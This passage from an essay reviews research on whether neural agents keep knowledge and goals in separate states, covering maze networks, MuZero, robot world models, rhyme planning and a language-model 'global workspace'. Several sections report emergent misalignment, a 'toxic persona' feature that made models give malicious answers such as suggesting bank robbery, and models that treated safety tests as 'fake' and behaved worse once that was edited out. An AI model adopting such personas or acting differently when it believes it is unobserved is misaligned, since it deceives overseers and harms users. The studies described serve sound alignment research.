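
The engineer could try writing a false target into the Sokoban agent's network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

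Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose whether to go to the cheese. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and three distances predicted its choice 82.4 per cent of the time. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even when the walking distance was the same. The network was therefore more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than the walking distance alone would suggest.

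Researchers studied a network that moves through mazes to reach cheese. About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that were active at the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the network by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, at the position where they wanted it to go.

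The experimenters describe this as retargeting a goal, but it could equally be a false belief, because the edited network behaves as if the cheese were somewhere else. The edit resembles the fact test, except that the fact is changed from inside the network. The network passes in part, since it can use its skill at mazes to reach the new place. For the goal test, the experimenters would have to make it seek something other than cheese, such as an object it had often passed. Only the network's choice of moves seems to depend on the cheese's position, so the state in these channels may be fused in use even though experimenters can edit the position.

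Editing the channels also gave only partial control. Raising the activity in all 11 channels worked slightly better than raising it in one, but moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The network was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. An engineer who edited only the cheese channels would have left the attraction to the corner in place, which is the risk that shard theory predicts for the hospital robot.

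### A model that works best for old habits

Unlike these agents, MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and video games, has a separate part that engineers designed to be its model. It learns the model while it learns to play, and uses it to search through possible moves by predicting their results. The model is trained to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions, not what the board or screen will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model could evaluate ways of playing other than the program's own.

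Researchers trained dozens of agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. For every possible sequence of a few actions, they compared the reward the agent's model predicted with the reward the sequence would actually bring. The predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also gave poor estimates of how well the same agents' later, better strategies would do.

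This matters for planning because a learned habit of play, called the policy prior, normally suggests which moves MuZero should examine. When He and colleagues removed its influence, search with the learned model still worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. They concluded that the policy prior both saves time and keeps the search among moves that the model can predict.

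The rewards never changed in these experiments, so this isn't quite the goal test. But a new goal usually requires unfamiliar behaviour, and the model was unreliable about unfamiliar behaviour even when the goal stayed the same. The simulated bacteria that learned only while climbing towards food had the same weakness. He and colleagues used small tasks, and they warn that their results may not apply to programs whose models have additional training objectives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MuZero's model as value equivalent. Training aims for value equivalence, but in He and colleagues' tests the model's errors grew with every step it predicted ahead, even for the agent's own play.

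### Robots that predict what they will see

Robotics engineers have to decide how closely to tie prediction to action. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements. A world action model also predicts the next camera images.

DreamZero, from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the largest of these models. Ye, Ge and colleagues built it from a network already trained on web footage to generate video (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). Given an instruction and the camera images so far, it generates a short video of the robot carrying out the instruction, together with the movements that would produce what the video shows. The robot performs the movements, real camera images replace the generated ones, and the network predicts again.

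DreamZero's generated video is a forecast that the robot then fulfils, as in Clark's account of desire. But DreamZero also has the real images, so it doesn't have to combine the hand's actual and intended positions into one estimate, even though one network handles both.

Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new places. Its performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by over 42 per cent, in relative terms, after training on 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot. The video didn't record the movements in a form the robot could copy, so DreamZero could learn how a task looks from watching and work out its own movements. This counts somewhat against Pezzulo and colleagues' view that passive training leaves knowledge ungrounded, though DreamZero had also learned from about 500 hours of robot data. The comparison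 with VLAs doesn't show whether predicting video caused DreamZero's advantage, since the systems differ in other ways too.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained four versions of one system, all starting from the same video generator, and tested them on more than 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
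| Learns to predict video, but acts without generating any | 91.8% |
| Generates video and movements together | 90.6% |
| Generates video first, then movements | 91.3% |
| Learns movements only | 83.8% |

Learning to predict video helped a lot, but generating it before acting made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the main benefit comes from what the network learns about the world in training. A defender of fused states could welcome the first version, which goes directly from observation to action and is more than four times as fast as systems that generate a predicted future first.

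But the network had trained on the tasks in that test. *iWAM* (2026) compared the first and third versions on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar surroundings, and the first did much worse. Its explanation is that the network's knowledge of how scenes change carries over to new settings, but doesn't reach the part that chooses movements unless the network imagines the future. If so, a direct link from seeing to doing is enough for practised tasks, as it was for the overtrained rats, but new tasks require the system to use its knowledge of how scenes change. Because the comparison changed tasks and surroundings together, it can't show how much of the gap came from the new goals. *iWAM* also argues that full pictures of the future aren't necessary, and that a system could learn to extract only the information it needs to act.

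*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tests four ways of adding prediction to a VLA. All four did better than a version that learned only actions, especially in long tasks. They also helped when the experimenters changed things like the camera, lighting and layout. These changes test whether a robot can cope with a different scene, but most of them don't change its goal.

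Some robot networks can also make predictions without acting on them. *Motus* (2025) describes a network that can choose movements, predict the result of movements someone else has chosen, or work out which movements would lead from one image to the next. It worked out the movements between images better than networks trained only for that task. The same network describes and directs, but it needn't do both at once, because it can use the same knowledge to answer a question or move an arm. Describing and directing are less separate in Cosmos Policy, another such system. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that it predicts what would happen and how valuable each outcome would be, and uses both predictions to choose between actions. If its task changed, it might predict an outcome correctly but still value it as it did for the old task.

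### A separate model and a picture of the goal

Other engineers keep the model and the planner separate. *World Action Planner* (2026) tested a planner with and without a model of the world, using the same vision-language system to propose actions in both versions. The version without the model carried out the actions immediately, while the other first predicted their results and searched for improvements. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters warned the version without the model about common mistakes. The version with the model still did better, which is evidence that checking proposed actions against predictions helps.

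V-JEPA 2 is closer to the design that LeCun proposed. Its model first learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting an abstract summary of missing parts instead of every pixel. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that 62 hours of robot recordings were then enough to teach the model how a robot arm's movements change a scene. A user supplies an image of the result they want, and a planner tries out many movements in the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to that image.

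Suppose the arm's hand is at 0 on a rail, and the model predicts that three possible movements would take it to −5, 3 and 8. If the goal image shows the hand at 10, the planner picks the third movement. If the goal image is changed to show the hand at −6, the planner picks the first. The predictions don't have to change, so the system passes the goal test by design. *World Models* (2026) reports that the system could plan on real arms without training or reward for the particular task.

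This success shows that a robot with separate parts can work, but not that training tends to produce one, since the engineers separated the parts. DreamZero is more informative about what training produces, but Ye and colleagues compared it with VLAs rather than with a planner like V-JEPA 2's. To pick up and move objects, V-JEPA 2 also needed the experimenters to supply intermediate goals. Like Toto, which could only be sent to landmarks, it can pursue only some kinds of goal. Its goals are given as images, which can show a cup on a shelf, but no single image can specify that the cup should be kept away from the edge.

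## What has been found in language models

People give language models goals in sentences, and a sentence can tell a robot to keep a cup away from the edge of a shelf, which no single picture can do. A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model until these probabilities match the way existing texts continue. At this stage the probabilities are a forecast, and when they are wrong, the training procedure corrects the model, not the text, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list and not the shopping.

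To make a language model write, a program picks the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. By design, the same probabilities describe how texts continue and direct what the system does.

Further training by reinforcement changes the standard for those numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of texts correctly call Australia's capital Canberra and 40 per cent call it Sydney. A perfect forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so it writes "Sydney" four times out of ten. Reinforcement raises the probability of answers that earn a reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original forecast. If r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

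p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here p₀ is the original forecast, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. If Canberra has a reward of 1, Sydney has a reward of 0 and β is 0.5, the two answers get weights of 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43 and 0.4, so the probability of Canberra rises to about 0.92. This new probability is a worse forecast of what people write but a better policy. It also combines information about texts and rewards that nobody could separate by looking at the 0.92, because a model that had only learned to predict, from texts that were right 92 per cent of the time, would give the same number.

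Any agent has to combine its facts and goals by the time it acts, so an output that reflects both doesn't show that they were combined all along. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word as a long list of numbers. Researchers search these lists for patterns called features or directions, which they can strengthen or remove while the model runs.

### Writing towards a rhyme

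Rhyming verse is a good place to look for plans, because the last word of a line limits which words can sensibly lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study of such planning in poetry, which Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed as well. They could even make the model end a line with "green", which didn't rhyme.

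Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 openly available models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines in ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and calculated the average difference in a tested model's activity between one family and another. Adding this difference at one word, usually the last of the first line, made most models rhyme with the new family about as often as they rhymed with the original family without the edit. One model had written a line that began "Soaring above" and ended with "sing", but after the edit the same opening led to "bathed in a golden light".

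To check whether the edit had changed more than the last word, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the models fill in that word again. Even without the first line, the models chose words from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards them. They found a similar effect in answers to questions, where an edit that moved a model from "eye" towards "heart" also made it write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

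These edits may not change a plan, though. Altering a model's activity at the word "pain" to resemble "sick" may only give the model a false record of how the first line ended, which it then rhymes with. The maze experiment with the cheese had the same ambiguity. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to find out where models keep the information. In several families of models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63 per cent of second lines to the new rhyme, though the estimate comes from only five pairs of couplets. It had almost no effect in the other models they tested, which kept drawing on the last word of the first line while writing the second, even though the probe could read the rhyme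 at the line break.

So a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has made a plan and stored it. Better evidence comes from edits that change the planned word but keep the rhyme. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a false record of the first line wouldn't explain why suppressing one produces the other. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a similar example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model. After a line ending in "night", the model was about to write "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, it wrote "morning light".

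The state for "fight" directs the line towards that ending and can do so through different words, which meets Ward's standard for a command. It is also a forecast that the model relies on, because "coming" is a good choice only if a word like "fight" follows. The article in "an eye" depends on the noun in the same way. In a similar example from Millikan, a woman who intends to take Thursday's train refuses a dentist's appointment because she will be on the train. A planned rhyme is therefore good evidence of fusion in content and in vehicle. It is weaker evidence of fusion in use, since one planned word can affect several choices before it.

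### Characters in texts and in conduct

Some features seem to affect everything a model writes, rather than a single line as a planned word does. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. It then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

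To find out why, Wang and colleagues broke the model's activity into 2.1 million features and picked out the thousand that had become more active after such training. They strengthened each one in the original model to see which made it misbehave. The most effective feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and weakening it made the models that had received this training behave better. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one.

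Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm, and they affected behaviour differently. The toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase them. So even a model that seems to have turned generally bad may have several tendencies that can vary separately, as shard theory would suggest.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar experiments on four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and the researchers could also use features to bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Anthropic researchers reported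 related results in 2025 with "persona vectors", directions for traits such as flattery, which they could use both to detect a trait and to produce it.

Reinforcement learning can also bring out these characters. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward only scores an answer, so it carries much less information than a set of villainous examples. The trained models still became broadly misaligned, and some mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something the model already represented.

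This feature is the strongest case in language models of a single state that both describes and directs. We should expect such a feature from the first stage of training, where recognising that a villain is speaking and predicting villainous words are almost the same task. Later training gives the model a character of its own to voice, usually a helpful assistant, and the feature becomes dangerous when it is active while the assistant is speaking.

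A model can nonetheless summarise *Macbeth* without recommending murder. To do that, it has to connect the trait with the right speaker. Wang and colleagues strengthened the feature at every word, which would override any such connection, so their edits don't show that representing a villain is enough to make a model act like one. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that later training helps models keep track of whose trait it is. After that training, a model represented its own words as "fictional" while it played another character. The same feature may therefore be able both to represent a villain and to make the model act like one, without doing both every time it is active.

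### Behaving as described

Describing a character can also affect a model's conduct when that character is the model itself. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answered in German, but gave no examples of Pangolin's answers. If the training included many different wordings of the description, the model could answer in German when a prompt identified it as Pangolin. In 2026, Tice and colleagues extended the idea to the first stage of training. Models trained on more text about AI systems behaving badly behaved worse, while more text about well-behaved systems improved their behavior.

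Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train it to act on them. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. After the training, representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" were active inside the model in those situations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

The objection to Millikan's example, in which a child hears that we don't eat peas with our fingers, also applies to these models. They may have learned only a fact, even though they appear to have acquired a tendency along with it. A model that already tends to behave like whichever character it is playing needs only a new belief about that character to behave differently. Berglund and colleagues' result fits this explanation well, because the German answers depended on a prompt that told the model who it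 was. A model told that it was some other chatbot could presumably still say in English that Pangolin speaks German.

The reflection training is harder to explain this way, because the model learned what to say, not a fact about how it behaves. Its behavior seems to have been shaped by what it was ready to say. This looks like a shared vehicle, an interpretation supported by the experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues removed the words. It isn't fusion in use, because the same contents can produce a statement on one occasion and good conduct on another.

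Training a model's choices can also change how it describes itself. In another experiment from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options, without ever calling the choices risky. When asked to describe themselves, the models said that they were inclined to take risks. We would not expect a habit like the overtrained rat's to produce such a report, because it only links a situation to a response. The models' reports might come from the state that drives their choices, or from a second state that training changed along with it. Removing either the risk-taking or the self-description and checking whether the other survived would help to decide between these explanations.

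### Preferences between outcomes

If a language model had goals separate from its knowledge, its choices might reveal them. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then tried to give each outcome a number so that a model usually chose the outcome with the higher number. No set of numbers will fit if a model prefers a holiday to a pay rise, the pay rise to a new car, and the new car to the holiday. Larger models made more consistent choices, and the researchers could also read the numbers from the models' internal activity with simple probes.

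Critics objected that the method forces a choice. A person who doesn't care which of two strangers wins a raffle will still name one if she has to, and her answer may depend on who comes first in the question. Averaging over both orders removes that bias, but it can also make indifference look like a small preference. Some of the consistency may also come from knowledge. A model that has learned from books that nearly everyone prefers health to illness can rank the two correctly, whatever it would do itself.

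That second explanation is the more serious one for anyone looking for separate goals. Inside the model, a high number for "a child recovers from an illness" could be a directive state that makes the model work for such recoveries, or it could equally be a descriptive state about how good people think they are. A probe would give the same reading in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter could give the model a task where two plans lead to different outcomes, without asking which outcome it prefers, and then change the number. If the model switched plans but still answered factual questions about the outcomes as before, the number would be functioning as a goal.

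The results so far are evidence that models rank outcomes in a form that isn't tied to one pair of outcomes or one question. This counts somewhat against fusion in use. The results don't show whether the ranking directs anything except answers about preferences.

### A store that many processes can use

There is clearer evidence that language models keep facts in a form that isn't tied to one response. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started from a theory that information in the human brain becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many separate processes can read. They asked whether a language model has a comparable store, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

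For each word in a model's vocabulary, researchers calculated the direction in the model's activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and they carry meaningful content mostly in the middle layers.

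When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8. The word "spider" was active inside the model, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the active word "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Over 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, a swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time.

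The researchers also made the same swap in different tasks. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The country facts pass this demanding test of fusion in use, because one edit to one state changed the answers to several questions.

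The directions come from words the model might say, so we would expect them to affect what it reports. To test whether they also affect reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the unspoken steps by another method and split each into a part inside the store and a remainder. The part inside accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from feeding back into the store, swapping it changed the answer in only 6 per cent.

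The model does other tasks without using the store. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read a Spanish passage. In another, they changed the model's internal character count from the forties to the sixties while it read lines about 46 characters long.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
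| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes in Spanish | Still writes in Spanish |
| Say how long the lines are | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Start a new line at the right point | Breaks at the usual length | Still breaks at the usual length |

The model must therefore hold the fact that the passage is in Spanish in at least two forms. One can be used to answer any question about the language, and the other keeps the model writing in Spanish. An edit to the first doesn't change the second, so the model would say that the passage was in French but continue it in Spanish. The hospital robot had the same problem when it avoided the broken lift while carrying medicine but waited for it while carrying linen. The character count is a more extreme case, because number words appeared in the store when a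 question required the number but not at all when the model only had to break its lines.

Removing the most active words left the model able to classify sentences and pick answers out of a text, but reduced its accuracy on questions with an unstated step to near zero. This resembles the division between habits and considered actions in rats. One large difference is that a rat's habit replaces a flexible action after long practice, while the model can use either form of a fact on the same passage, depending on the question.

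Besides facts, the store contains plans, such as the rhyme "fight" and a choice of strategy. In one experiment, researchers told a model that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to decide whether to repeat that choice. "Repeat" or "switch" became active before the model answered, and swapping them reversed its decision. Facts and plans thus seem to share a format, and at least some of each can be changed individually. In safety tests, models sometimes represented the situation as "fake", and removing such words from the store could bring out harmful behaviour that hadn't appeared before. If the edit changed only what the model took the situation to be, this is a version of the fact test, with the same tendencies producing different behaviour.

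Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and the method can identify only contents that fit in a single token. Outside scientists have commented on the work, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the Anthropic report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Repeating the experiments on other companies' models would provide better evidence than a commentary that helped shape the report.

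### Looking for an agent's goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find the goal of a model that was carrying out a task, which none of the experiments above set out to do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they drew small mazes in text and had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, move to a goal square one step at a time, reasoning in writing before each move.

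A probe applied to the model's activity before the model reasoned could label about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even in mazes 15 squares wide, but was worse at finding the walls. Probes that only compute weighted sums did much worse, so the map isn't stored in an easily readable form. The recovered map still helped to explain the model's behaviour. On average across different kinds of maze, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the maze the probe recovered. When the model makes such a move, it may be pursuing its goal competently with a faulty map.

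After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting five or more moves ahead, though the probe rarely got such a long sequence right. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning turns a broad picture of the maze into a decision about what to do next. If so, the model starts with something closer to a description and ends with something closer to an instruction. Alternatively, the map may still have been there in a form that this probe couldn't decode.

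Attempts to change the model's moves by editing its internal activity were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced this activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the text showing the maze or just before the answer. Editing one layer at the points where their probes had worked had no effect. As with the rhymes, the model may not use the information that a researcher can read in a particular place.

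Even a successful edit would have changed only where the model took the goal square to be, which, as with the cheese, is a fact about the maze. The goal itself, to reach that square, was in the prompt. A user can change that goal with a sentence, and a capable language model will usually head for the new destination at once. This may not show that the model passes the goal test, even though it seems to do so more easily than any rat. The test requires a goal that the system has never pursued in that setting, and a model that has read about almost every ordinary human goal may already have learned what people with each of them do.

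The mazes with keys show a limit to the prompt's control over this model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, yet the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training texts that keys in games are worth having. If they are right, the association works like the shard that draws the hospital robot back to its old ward, and rewriting the prompt would change the model's destination without removing its tendency to go for keys.
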